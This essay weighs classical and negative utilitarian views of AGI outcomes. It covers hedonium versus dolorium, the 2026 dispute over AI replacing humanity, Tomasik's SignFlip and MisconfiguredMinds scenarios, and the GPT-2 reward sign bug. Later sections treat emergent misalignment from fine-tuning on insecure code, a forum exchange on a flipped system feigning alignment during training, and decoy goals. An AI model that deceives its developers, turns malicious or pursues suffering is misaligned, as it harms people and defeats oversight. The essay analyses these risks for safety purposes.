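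- **Antifrustrationism** is about preferences. Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, argues that, other things equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference. A trillion minds that want fourteen stars to exist, and get their wish, are therefore no better than no minds. If they also want something they can't have, their existence makes things worse.
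- **Tranquilism** is about experiences. Lukas Gloor, who proposed it in 2017, holds that an experience is as good as it can be when the person having it has no craving to change it. Bliss is then no better than complete contentment, and pleasure is valuable when it takes a craving away. Blissful digital minds without cravings would be flawless, but so would the empty galaxies.

MacAskill argues against neutrality in "Is It Good to Make Happy People?", a chapter of *What We Owe the Future* (2022). One of his arguments, which builds on Broome's work, concerns a couple with three options. They can have no child, a child whose life will be good despite frequent migraines, or a child whose life will be otherwise the same but without migraines. If adding a happy person leaves the world exactly as good as before, having either child is exactly as good as having none. Having one child must then be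 as good as having the other, but having the child without migraines is clearly better.

A defender of neutrality can answer that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse, but not exactly equally good either. This avoids the contradiction but creates another problem, which Broome calls greedy neutrality. Suppose that settling the galaxies slightly harmed everyone on Earth and also created 10^38 happy minds. If we can't rank the world with those minds against the world without them, we may also be unable to say that settlement makes the world worse overall, even though the harm is the only effect that is supposed to count.

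The argument about migraines doesn't refute the absolute view, antifrustrationism or tranquilism. On these views, having a child with migraines is worse than having no child, and having a child without migraines is at best as good as having none. These views allow a consistent ranking of all three options, but only because they assign no positive value to a good life.

MacAskill also thinks that any good argument that creating a miserable life is bad will support the view that creating a flourishing one is good. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023), Vinding replies that many arguments support only the first claim. A miserable life is a problem for the person living it, while the absence of a happy life is not a problem for anyone. He also criticises MacAskill for not asking in his chapter whether happy lives can outweigh miserable ones, a question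 Vinding thinks matters more for our priorities. He is right about this in the case of the galaxies, because nobody could guarantee that all 10^38 minds would be happy.

Richard Yetter Chappell makes a different objection in *Rethinking the Asymmetry* (2017), and Vinding replies to it in the collection as well. Chappell thinks the Asymmetry seems intuitive at first but less so on reflection. Couples have no duty to have children, but more general principles can explain this, such as the limits on what morality can demand of us. If so, the intuition should weaken when creating happy lives requires no sacrifice from anyone, as when an AGI fills empty galaxies with them.

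Chappell's explanation works well for parents, and it means that everyday morality supports neutrality less than it seems to. But it doesn't show that the empty galaxies lack anything. Vinding's thought experiment about starting from an empty world suggests that some people still feel no urge to add bliss even when doing so would burden nobody. They can consistently hold that view, although it commits them to saying that nothing would be lost if all the joy the universe could contain never existed. People who can't believe that have a good reason to reject antifrustrationism and tranquilism, but they still need to ask how much suffering they would accept in exchange for the joy.

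### Whether pleasure costs as much energy as pain

For a classical utilitarian, that question depends partly on technology. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman (2012) imagines hedonium, computing hardware optimized to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and dolorium, its counterpart for pain. A civilization that devoted a significant share of a galaxy to either would create so much pleasure or pain that human and animal life would barely affect the total.

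Let h be the units of pleasure that hedonium produces per joule, and d the units of pain that dolorium produces per joule. If a civilization spends energy P on hedonium and energy N on dolorium, the classical total is:

hP − dN

This is positive when P/N is greater than d/h. If h and d are equal, the future is good on balance as long as hedonium gets more energy than dolorium. Shulman thinks quite weak benevolence could be enough for this. But if the same amount of energy produces a thousand times as much pain as pleasure, hedonium must get more than a thousand times as much energy as dolorium. At that ratio, even a future that spends 99.8% of the combined energy on pleasure is negative on balance.

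Shulman expects by default that h equals d. In humans, the worst pains may well be more intense than the best pleasures, but he thinks evolution explains this. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing within moments, while no single meal or sex act affects those chances as much per second. Natural selection therefore favored making injury hurt more than success feels good. Designers of digital minds would not be bound by this pressure, and could try to create pleasures as rewarding as the worst torments are unpleasant.

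Gwern, a commenter on Shulman's post, objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, and that horrific pain is easy to induce by stimulating nerves while pleasure is hard to induce. Shulman replied that he had meant to set aside evolutionary arguments of this kind. That is a fair reply about nerves, which evolved to detect damage, but it doesn't give us a positive reason to expect equality. If we know almost nothing about how to build either kind of hardware, we should be uncertain about d/h rather than confident that it is 1.

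Uncertainty about this ratio can change the conclusion even if 1 is the most likely value. Suppose there is a 90% chance that d equals h and a 10% chance that d is 1,000 times h, with h the same in both cases. The expected value of d is then 100.9 times h. If hedonium gets 100 times as much energy as dolorium, the future is probably very good, but its expected classical value is slightly negative. These probabilities are also invented, and adding an equal chance that pleasure is 1,000 times as efficient would raise the expected value.

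Knutsson doubts that the question has a clear meaning. In a 2017 reply to Shulman, he asks us to imagine comparing the energy efficiency of fear and pride, with "fearons" and "pridons" as units. We couldn't make the comparison without knowing what counted as one fearon. Pleasure and pain have the same problem. Just noticeable differences could serve as units, but it's unclear what would count as one in optimized hardware. A machine built to maximize noticeable steps of pain might produce a huge number of them without suffering very severely.

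He also points out that hardware could produce the largest sum of pleasure by creating many mild pleasures rather than a few intense ones. So equal efficiency doesn't show that the best pleasure is as intense as the worst pain, which is what matters on a threshold view. And h and d leave out the cost of developing the hardware. Dolorium might be easier to build than hedonium even if both run equally efficiently.

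Vinding raises a more basic doubt in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection”*. If we mainly act to satisfy bothersome needs and desires, there may be no pleasures better than perfect contentment. In that case h is zero, and even a classical utilitarian should consider hedonium worthless.

A weak negative utilitarian values the same future at hP − kdN, so she considers it good only if P/N is greater than k × d/h. Someone with k = 10 who thinks that h and d are equal will therefore make the same choices as a classical utilitarian who thinks that pain is ten times as efficient as pleasure. Shulman proposes distinguishing the two kinds of utilitarian by the trade-offs they would make between hedonium and dolorium. Knutsson objects that we can't tell from such trade-offs whether people disagree about values or about technology.

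Even on Shulman's assumptions, the amounts of hedonium and dolorium may not be independent. Another commenter argued that enemies can threaten a civilization that wants hedonium with dolorium, while threats of mass torture would be pointless if nobody powerful cared about pleasure or pain. If he is right, the futures with the most happiness may also carry the highest risk of extreme suffering. Someone replied by asking whether promises of extreme pleasure might be just as common as threats.

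### The dispute over replacing humanity

In September 2026 these arguments became part of a public dispute about who should build AI. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that total utilitarianism (its term for the classical view) at AI companies endangers humanity. The person who shared the commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, in the discussion *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, credits it to Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety.

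The commentary accurately reports Shulman and Bostrom's term "super-beneficiary", their 99.99% split and their claim that a world populated by such beings would contain much more well-being. It also quotes Richard Sutton, a leading AI researcher, as saying that human extinction would be acceptable "if it was really true that we were holding the universe back". Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* reports the same remark from an interview with the *Wall Street Journal*. But the commentary classes Sutton as an accelerationist, someone who wants to maximize intelligence and complexity, so his remark is not evidence about utilitarians.

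There is little evidence about how many people hold such views. The commentary relies on Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley. He estimates that roughly one in ten AI professionals would accept human extinction on moral grounds, because they expect AI to be better than we are and to improve the universe by replacing us. He estimates that another 5% would accept it because they think AI will be fitter for survival. These are one person's estimates, and someone can believe that AI will be morally superior without being a utilitarian. Landymore quotes Jaron Lanier, a founding figure in virtual reality, who thinks that few people favor AI over humanity but that those who do hold influential positions.

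To show that utilitarians are influential, the commentary lists personal and professional ties between senior staff at Anthropic and founders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. These ties don't show that any of these people are total utilitarians, and the commentary concedes that perhaps none of them would endorse extinction. It also cites an argument for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs", apparently from Bentham's Bulldog's *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026). The post's subtitle adds a condition the commentary omits: "Once they're aligned, coherent, and well-tested."

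The commentary infers from this evidence that utilitarians who can't have both guaranteed human survival and near-maximal well-being might risk extinction. Classical utilitarianism does imply this. Suppose a future with only humans is worth 1 unit and a universe of blissful AIs is worth 1,000,000, while failure leaves nobody alive and is worth 0. A classical utilitarian then prefers any chance above one in a million of the blissful universe to a guaranteed human future. It is speculation that people at AI companies would act this way, because people who find a theory plausible often refuse to follow it that far.

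People in the forum discussion replied that effective altruists worry a great deal about human extinction, and that a utilitarian can want humans to stay in control because AIs might be incapable of well-being or might have negative well-being. The first possibility is a weaker reason than it seems, because even if there is only a 1% chance that the AIs can feel anything, the blissful universe in the example is still worth 10,000 in expectation. The possibility of misery matters much more, because a universe with equal chances of bliss and equally intense misery has an expected classical value of zero.

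Another participant pointed out that a misaligned AI would pursue its own arbitrary goals rather than anyone's well-being, so even someone who wants to create flourishing AIs must first solve alignment. Someone replied that an AI that aimed to maximize its own well-being might succeed while wiping out humans.

Bostrom's argument for safety over speed gives classical utilitarians a stronger reason not to gamble. If the resources of the galaxies last a billion years, waiting a thousand years loses only about a millionth of them. So keeping humans in control while we find out whether AIs can be happy would lose little value, even by the classical formula. This doesn't fully answer the commentary's concern that utilitarians would see a hypothetical public vote to keep humans in charge as a permanent "lock-in". If the restriction really were permanent, the loss would be enormous by the classical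 formula.

An absolute negative utilitarian has no such reason to overrule the vote, since bliss among AIs adds nothing to her total. She would compare how much suffering each future is likely to contain, and might prefer either one. The commentary's argument depends on the value of creating happiness, so it doesn't apply in the same form to every utilitarian.

One forum participant complained that the commentary rejects impartiality because it leads to a conclusion people dislike. Impartial utilitarianism would also have required slave owners to free their slaves, which they would have disliked too. The commentary's alternative, from *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026), weights each being's well-being by its connection to the person choosing. This avoids handing the universe to unfamiliar AIs, but the weights create other problems. According to *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*,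 which appeared before the commentary, the illustrative figures in *Eigenism* imply that you matter about 360 billion times as much as a foreign stranger.

People can oppose replacement without such a theory. *Why I am not a successionist* grants that utilitarianism implies we should accept replacement by an AI that successfully maximizes value, but rejects that conclusion out of a preference for one's own kind, like people's preference for their own families. People who share this preference can agree with classical utilitarians that a universe of happy digital minds would be better than an empty one and still oppose humanity's replacement.

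## An AGI that pursues the opposite of human values

In a near miss, the makers of an AGI almost succeed in aligning it, and the remaining error makes the outcome very bad. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering in the far future, discusses near misses on his website, Reducing Suffering. He uses the phrase for "something that falls just short of success", rather than for a narrowly avoided disaster, as in accident reports.

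Most goals an AGI could have give no weight to suffering. An AGI that maximized the number of paperclips, the usual example of a badly misaligned system, might kill us for raw materials but would gain nothing from our pain as such. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that almost succeeding in giving an AGI human values creates a greater risk of suffering. Suffering would then be an important factor in the AGI's decisions, so a further error could lead it to increase suffering.

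In SignFlip, Tomasik's simplest example, an AGI contains a perfect description of what humans value, a value function V. Tomasik assumes here that humans have a single coherent set of values. The makers tell the AGI to maximize V, but a cosmic ray flips a sign in the computer's memory, and the AGI maximizes −V instead. To use invented numbers, suppose V assigns 90 to a flourishing future, 0 to an empty universe and −1,000 to a universe full of torment. Then −V assigns them −90, 0 and 1,000, so the AGI fills every galaxy it can reach with torment.

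Tomasik hopes that this example is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would fix errors caused by cosmic rays, and separate teams could each write down V and compare their versions. But people do make mistakes of this kind. In 2016, John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received an email disguised as a security warning from Google. An aide asked the campaign's IT staff whether it was real, and one of them replied that it was "a legitimate email" when he had meant to type "illegitimate". The mistake gave hackers access to the account. Tomasik notes that a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

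In SignFlip, a more accurate description of human values makes the outcome worse. If campaigners persuade most people that insects matter, the flipped AGI will also torment astronomical numbers of ants and cockroaches. The Center on Long-Term Risk similarly warns about efforts to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings.

### Why both theories have the same worst outcome

In SignFlip, an AGI with negative utilitarian values would be no safer than one with classical utilitarian values, because the two theories agree about which outcome is worst. A negative utilitarian might have hoped otherwise, since an AGI with her values would care more about preventing suffering.

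Suppose an AGI controls a fixed amount of resources. It spends a share x on making happiness and a share y on making suffering, where x + y is at most 1. If all the resources together could produce a units of happiness or b units of suffering, then H = ax and S = by. The classical value, ax − by, and the weak value, ax − kby, are both lowest when x is 0 and y is 1. The absolute value, −by, is lowest when y is 1, which leaves nothing for happiness. The lexical view ranks the outcome with the most suffering last, so its worst outcome is also the one where everything goes to suffering.

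The table sets a and b at 100 (invented) and adds a theory that Tomasik calls positive utilitarianism, on which only happiness counts.

| Goal given to the AGI | Outcome if it works | Outcome if the sign flips |
|---|---|---|
| Classical: H − S | H = 100, S = 0 | H = 0, S = 100 |
| Weak: H − kS | H = 100, S = 0 | H = 0, S = 100 |
| Lexical: S, then H | H = 100, S = 0 | H = 0, S = 100 |
| Absolute: −S | Any outcome with S = 0 | H = 0, S = 100 |
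| Happiness only: H | H = 100, S = 0 | Any outcome with H = 0 |

Of these goals, only maximizing happiness while ignoring suffering gives any protection if the goal is reversed. An AGI that minimized happiness could achieve its goal by killing everyone, and would have no reason to prefer torment to an empty universe. It could still cause suffering as a means to some other end, but it wouldn't devote the universe to it. Tomasik jokes that this may be the only good argument for positive utilitarianism. As a moral theory, positive utilitarianism has an obvious flaw, because it prefers 101 units of happiness with a million units of suffering to 100 units of happiness with none.

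On the lexical threshold view, the worst outcome devotes all resources to suffering beyond the threshold. This may differ from the classical worst outcome if a unit of mild pain takes fewer resources to produce than a unit of agony. Suppose the same resources could produce 100 units of mild pain or 60 units of agony. A flipped classical AGI would produce the mild pain, while a flipped threshold AGI would produce the agony. Someone who holds the threshold view would then have reason to prefer that the AGI's makers use the classical formula.

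The argument also assumes that happiness doesn't help to produce suffering. But victims might suffer more when they have something to lose. Suppose the first outcome has 100 units of suffering, the most possible, and 10 units of happiness, while the second has 95 units of suffering and no happiness. The classical totals are −90 and −95, so a flipped classical AGI would choose the second outcome and a flipped absolute one would choose the first, though both outcomes are catastrophic and the difference between them is small.

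Utilitarians who agree about the worst outcome can still disagree about how much risk to take. As with the attempt to fill the galaxies with happy minds, the acceptable chance of failure depends on k. If success would produce as much happiness as a flip would produce suffering, a weak negative utilitarian prefers the attempt to a universe of unfeeling paperclips when the chance of a flip is below 1/(1 + k). This threshold is 50% for a classical utilitarian and 6.25% for someone with k = 15. An absolute negative utilitarian would refuse at any chance above zero. But a realistic future would contain some suffering, so she would have something to gain from an AGI that tried to prevent it.

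### When a concern for suffering backfires

Tomasik asks whether that gain is worth the risk of a flip. Let the greatest possible amount of suffering be 1, and let d be the share of it that the future will contain by default. Suppose we give an AGI a concern for suffering. At best the concern works and suffering falls from d to 0. With probability p the sign flips and suffering rises from d to 1, an increase of 1 − d. The expected suffering is then:

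(1 − p) × 0 + p × 1 = p

Without a concern for suffering, the AGI would cause expected suffering of d. Giving it the concern therefore increases expected suffering when p, the chance of a flip, is greater than d. In Tomasik's example, d is one in a million. If the chance of a flip were one in 100,000, the concern would multiply expected suffering by ten.

A goal of producing something rare is much safer. Few paperclips will exist by default compared with the number that an AGI could make. If the default is a share r of the maximum and the AGI's goal is flipped with probability p, an AGI meant to make paperclips produces 1 − p of the maximum in expectation. This is because a working AGI makes as many as possible and a flipped one makes none. For someone who wants paperclips, this is better than the default as long as p is below 1 − r. If r is one in a million, giving the AGI this goal is better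 than the default unless a flip is almost certain. Tomasik points out that happiness is like paperclips, because there is little of it to lose compared with what an AGI could create.

The break-even calculation assumes that a concern for suffering, if it works, removes all suffering. If the AGI could remove only half, the break-even probability would fall to about one in two million. The calculation also assumes that a flipped AGI causes as much suffering as is physically possible. If it caused only 1% of that, the break-even probability would rise to one in 10,000.

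The value of d is harder to defend, and Tomasik offers one in a million only as an illustration. He says it might be higher because an AGI whose only goal is paperclips would have no inhibition against simulating people and animals in unbearable pain if the simulations helped its calculations. If AGIs did this on a large scale and d were one in a thousand, a concern for suffering would be worth the risk as long as the flip probability was no higher than one in a thousand.

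The weight k doesn't affect this break-even point. Suppose the AGI will pursue happiness in any case, and its makers are deciding only whether to add a concern for suffering. Adding it changes expected suffering from d to p and, in a simple case, leaves expected happiness unchanged. A weak negative utilitarian multiplies both d and p by k, and so reaches the same answer as a classical utilitarian. The two can disagree if the makers have no way to teach an AGI about happiness without also teaching it about suffering. Then leaving out the concern for suffering means giving up the happiness too, and a classical utilitarian will accept a much higher risk of a flip to keep that happiness.

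Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and doesn't conclude that people should care less about suffering. He suspects that such concern does a lot of good, at least among people who can research questions like this one. He is less sure that anyone should write that concern explicitly into an AGI. The distinction is reasonable because a person who cares about suffering is very unlikely to start maximizing it after a single error.

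### The sign error in GPT-2

Something like SignFlip has happened on a small scale. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes training GPT-2, an early language model, to write text that people liked. People picked the best of four continuations of a passage, and OpenAI used these choices to reward the model. This version of GPT-2 had 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to teach it positive or vividly descriptive writing. When the training worked, people preferred the new model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time for positive writing and 86% for descriptive writing.

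While reorganizing their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of a penalty for straying from natural language, so the model wrote fluent text with negative sentiment. The researchers had told human raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only when it had finished. OpenAI suggested that something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop a production line, could have prevented this.

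The bug worked the same way as SignFlip. The low ratings were supposed to steer the model away from explicit text, but the error made them steer it toward such text. If the instructions hadn't singled out explicit text, the flipped model would have been less likely to produce it.

The output that OpenAI described as "maximally bad" was the worst only according to ratings of short pieces of text, while V covers everything humans value. GPT-2 also could not interfere when the researchers discovered the problem. The incident shows that a team of experts can reverse a training objective by accident, but we can infer very little from it about how often this would happen or whether a much more capable system would end up pursuing −V.

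In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, an online discussion of the incident, one participant guessed that there was less than a one in a million chance that an AI trained from scratch on a reversed objective would kill everyone before anybody noticed. In his experience, such a system usually learns nothing, and he thought developers would see the problem early and switch it off. Another participant first guessed about one in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten, but lowered this to about one in 30,000 because of this argument.

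Developers would probably catch a sign error early, which is a good reason to think this outcome is unlikely, though the GPT-2 researchers didn't notice theirs until training was over. A participant asked whether a flipped system could pretend to be aligned during training. The reply was that a system needs time to learn how to deceive, and developers would spot the error before then. This reply doesn't cover a system that is already very capable when its developers insert a goal as a piece of code. The participant who gave the lowest estimate accepted that a sign error could be dangerous in that case, but he doubted anyone would build AGI that way. He added that if they did, we should already be worried about writing the goal correctly.

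If d is one in a million, the estimate of one in 30,000 is about 33 times the break-even probability, and the lower estimate is below it. But the two participants were guessing about catastrophes, and only some of those would involve the most suffering possible. The lower estimate also partly reflects caution. The participant who gave it said he didn't go below one in a million because he distrusts very small probabilities, and he thought acting on a number chosen for that reason would be a form of Pascal's mugging. In that thought experiment, a stranger demands money by threatening something so terrible that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying.

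He has a point about the number, but someone who can't tell whether p is one in a million or one in a billion can't claim either that a concern for suffering does harm or that it is safe. The stronger reason to take precautions is that some, such as having a second person check the sign of a reward, take very little effort whatever the exact value of p.

### Bad training data that makes models broadly harmful

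Training can also turn a model's behavior against human values even when every sign in the code is correct. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, by training it further on 6,000 ordinary programming requests answered with insecure code. Nothing in the examples mentioned the security flaws or any wish to do harm. Afterwards the model often gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports the effect in roughly 20% of responses from GPT-4o and about 50% from the newer GPT-4.1. The malicious answers ranged from misogyny to plans to destroy humanity.

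*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, reports similar results with other kinds of bad data. The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, and trained GPT-4o on wrong answers. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers led to slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. The effect also appeared when the researchers merely rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for giving bad answers. When they mixed good and bad data, 25% bad data was enough to cause some misalignment with health advice, and 75% was enough with code.

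To find out why, Wang and colleagues used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate patterns, called features. One feature became more active in every misaligned model. It responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o's activity made it answer like a comically evil villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their bad behavior. The researchers suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from the text it first trains on. In their view, training on bad answers then strengthens its tendency to imitate villains, because villains are more likely to give such answers, and the model picks up villains' other habits too.

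In this research, changing a sign does make a model better or worse, since adding a pattern causes misalignment and subtracting the same pattern suppresses it. But a model that acts like a villain is still far from one that maximizes −V. The misaligned GPT-4o gave acceptable or at least non-malicious answers most of the time, whereas an AGI that minimized V would always choose the worst option it could find. Robbing a bank is also far from the worst thing a person could do. The misalignment was also easy to remove. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to restore the model trained on insecure code, and the same amount of good health advice left only 0.5% of its answers misaligned.

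These models may not be moving towards anything. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that training on insecure code erodes the alignment produced by earlier training. If so, the model is losing its values, which is less like SignFlip than acquiring the opposite ones. Drake and Eberstadt looked for both erosion and movement towards the harmful persona in models from the Qwen2.5 family. Fine-tuning caused a lot of erosion whether or not a model became broadly misaligned, but only the misaligned models moved towards the persona. This evidence favors the persona explanation, at least for that family.

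Their other results suggest that the effect depends on details of training that seem morally irrelevant. When they trained a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code, 3.4% of its responses were misaligned if they adjusted only a small set of added weights, but only 0.3% were if they adjusted all the weights. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) applies the same scoring thresholds to models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, so work on the effect now extends beyond OpenAI's models.

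One of Drake and Eberstadt's experiments comes close to Tomasik's worry that trying to prevent harm can increase it. They trained a model on bad medical advice while steering its internal activity away from the harmful persona. This raised the rate of misaligned responses from about 24% to about 50%, while steering in random directions didn't raise it. They got the same result with three random starting points. So a safeguard that reduces misalignment in a finished model can make it worse when developers apply it during training. But the experiment doesn't involve a flipped sign or any general concern for suffering, and it tested only one kind of bad data in one family of models.

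We can't estimate the probability of SignFlip from these experiments. The researchers chose harmful data on purpose and tested answers to questions, while the break-even calculation requires the probability that an AGI will end up pursuing the worst outcome by accident and succeed. The experiments do support the more modest claim that training on a few thousand examples can turn a well-behaved model into a malicious one, which matters for proposals about how to design an AGI.

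### Keeping an AGI far from the worst outcome

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, defines a hyperexistential risk as the risk of an AGI whose outcome is worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He proposes that an AGI's design should be far from any design that would cause such an outcome, so that no simple error could turn one into the other. An AGI that maximizes V violates this principle, because changing one sign gives an AGI that maximizes −V.

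An explicit V also creates a danger even when nothing goes wrong inside the AGI. Someone who wants to extort the AGI can use V to work out which outcome it ranks lowest, then threaten to bring that outcome about because this would be the most effective threat. Some of these threats might be carried out.

Yudkowsky wants AGI designers to stay further away from some disasters than others. Any AGI powerful enough to save the world is probably close in design to one that would destroy it, so designers can only try to prevent the errors that would produce the destructive one. Similarly, a calculator that answers 34 to 17 + 17 is very close to one that answers −34, and we just try to make sure it works. But very few designs lead to a fate worse than death, so he thinks designers can stay well away from all of them.

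One way to create some distance is to add a decoy to the AGI's goal, which becomes U = V + W, where W gives an enormous penalty to something harmless that would never otherwise happen. In Yudkowsky's example, the penalized thing is a piece of paper with a particular meaningless string of characters. If the sign of U flips, the AGI fills the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. An extortionist would also threaten to print the paper. Because the classical and negative theories have the same worst outcome, the same decoy could protect an AGI with either goal.

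For the decoy to work, a flipped AGI must prefer printing paper to causing suffering. Suppose the resources for one sheet could instead produce 1,000 units of suffering (an invented figure). If each unit of suffering lowers V by 1, each sheet must lower U by more than 1,000. A working AGI would then allow 1,000 units of suffering to prevent one sheet from being printed. This does no harm as long as nobody prints the paper, but it gives anyone who can print it a great deal of power over the AGI.

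Yudkowsky thinks the decoy would fail for another reason. A capable AGI could work out that the paper is a threat only because U mentions it. Judged by U, the best way to prevent the paper is to build a successor without W. That successor would have V alone as its goal, so a single sign error would again be enough for disaster.

He suggests that W could penalize an event that we don't care about but that would otherwise happen at least once in the universe. A successor without W would allow the event, so the AGI would have a reason to keep W. The designers would have to choose an event that is easy to prevent and set the penalty carefully, or the AGI would neglect V to prevent the event. Even then, W would only help against errors that flip all of U. If a mistake flipped V before the designers added W, the goal would be −V + W, and the AGI would pursue torment while still preventing the event.

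The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions a related idea, surrogate goals, which modify an AI's preferences to make conflict less harmful. Ideally, an extortionist would target the surrogate, so carrying out the threat would do little damage. Surrogate goals are easier to achieve than protection against a sign error, because the AGI still works as intended and can benefit from keeping the surrogate.

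Yudkowsky's preferred solution is to leave the worst outcomes out of the AGI's goal. An early AGI could carry out limited tasks and avoid every side effect that its operators haven't approved. It would then avoid causing torment without having a description of torment in its goal. If people train it by labeling examples, they could give death and fates worse than death the same label, "bad". Flipping the sign would then produce something bad, perhaps everyone's death, but the labels wouldn't single out torment. In the GPT-2 case, raters would have given every unacceptable continuation the same low rating, so the flipped reward wouldn't have favored explicit text over other unacceptable text.

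Language models make complete ignorance harder to achieve than it may have seemed in 2017. They learn from human writing, which contains a lot of cruelty and is probably the source of the toxic persona. Yudkowsky warned that an AGI might reconstruct V even from labels that hide the difference between death and torture. Developers can still try to keep this knowledge out of the goal by letting a model learn what torture is without ever training it to rank torture as worse than death. The experiments on insecure code suggest that this won't always be enough, because the models became malicious even though the new data contained no examples of malice.

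Leaving torture out of the ranking also has a moral drawback. An AGI that treats death and torture as equally bad has no reason to choose death over torture when those are the only options, and negative utilitarians care about the difference more than almost anyone. They may still have good reason to accept this drawback, since p could easily be greater than d and the AGI wouldn't have to make such choices if its operators limited it to approved tasks. A classical utilitarian would give up more, because an AGI limited in this way wouldn't fill the galaxies with happy minds. But Bostrom's argument about delay implies that she would lose very little by waiting until people could build a more ambitious system that they had better reason to trust.

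## An AGI that creates minds that suffer by mistake

Brian Tomasik's other example of a near miss, MisconfiguredMinds, is also on Reducing Suffering. In it, people ask an AGI to fill the universe with as many happy creatures as possible. The AGI tries to do this, and no sign is reversed, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so the brains it builds are a little abnormal. The new minds have severe and lasting mental illnesses, such as depression, anxiety or schizophrenia, and their lives go very badly.

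The suffering is a side effect, so Tomasik expects much less of it per unit of resources than in SignFlip, where the AGI aims for torment. He still finds the prospect terrifying. He thinks the example is perhaps slightly more realistic than SignFlip, though probably also too simple.

People also sometimes cause suffering by mistake. Tomasik cites the Buddhist tradition of releasing animals that are about to die, which has grown into a trade. Buyers order birds in bulk to free them, and hunters wait nearby to trap them again. This trade wouldn't exist if nobody cared about animals. Tomasik presumes that concern for animals prevents more suffering than it causes today, but he doubts that we can assume the same about an AGI with a mistaken idea of welfare and the resources of many galaxies.

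### Why the choice of goal matters here

An AGI with a classical goal and one with a negative goal cause the same disaster in SignFlip but not in MisconfiguredMinds, because there the mistake does harm only if the AGI creates minds.

Suppose the AGI expects each new mind to have 10 units of happiness and no suffering, but each actually has 2 units of happiness and 6 of suffering (invented numbers). An AGI that maximizes H − S expects to gain 10 units per mind, so it creates as many as it can. If it creates N minds, the true classical total is −4N. An AGI that maximizes happiness alone, the safest goal in SignFlip, would also create as many as it can. An AGI that only minimizes suffering might make the same wrong prediction, but it has no reason to create a mind that it expects not to suffer, and it has a reason not to if it sees even a tiny chance that the mind will suffer. Tomasik concludes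 that negative utilitarianism would best avoid this risk.

His conclusion holds for the absolute view but not for every negative view. An AGI with the weak goal H − kS creates the minds whatever k is, because the AGI expects S to be zero. An AGI with the lexical goal also creates them if it is certain that they will never suffer, since happiness then breaks the tie. An AGI with the threshold goal only has to be certain that none of them will suffer beyond the threshold. Giving suffering extra weight therefore helps only if the AGI thinks it might be wrong about whether the minds will suffer.

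The absolute goal is also dangerous, because an AGI that minimized suffering would have a reason to end all sentient life, as R. N. Smart's ruler would. It could also misunderstand suffering as easily as another AGI could misunderstand happiness. For example, it might spread across the galaxy to help animals on other planets, using workers whose pain it failed to recognize.

People who hold different theories can also disagree about whether a mistake was a disaster. If each mind had 6 units of happiness and 4 of suffering, the classical total would be +2 per mind. A classical utilitarian would be disappointed but would still prefer this universe to an empty one, while an absolute negative utilitarian would consider it a catastrophe. Many people with depression or schizophrenia are glad to be alive, so whether MisconfiguredMinds is a near miss on the classical view depends on how ill the minds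 are, and Tomasik assumes they are very ill.

The amount of suffering also depends on which minds the AGI's makers care about. Tomasik notes that a cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so an AGI might be able to simulate about 28 cows with the computing power needed for one human. If a cow's suffering matters a tenth as much as a human's, a universe of misconfigured cows would be 2.8 times as bad as a universe of misconfigured humans. He calls this a crude calculation. Concern for digital minds could matter far more, because computers could run vastly more minds than there could be biological humans. An AGI that cared only about biological minds would therefore have far fewer chances to make this mistake.

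### Suffering under an indifferent AGI

To decide whether a near miss is worse than a complete failure of alignment, we need to know how much suffering a complete failure would cause. The paperclip maximizer is indifferent to suffering, but it might still cause a lot of it. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, describe three routes by which an AGI could do so:

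- **Suffering subroutines** are worker robots or programs that can feel pain, which an AGI builds to carry out its plans.
- **Mind crime** is the mistreatment of conscious beings inside an AGI's simulations.
- **Flawed realization** happens when an AGI's goal gets human values mostly right but contains a flaw that drastically changes the outcome.

In MisconfiguredMinds, an AGI that cares about minds creates them, but makes mistakes that cause them to suffer. The other two routes to suffering don't require the AGI to care about minds, so an indifferent AGI could cause suffering by either one.

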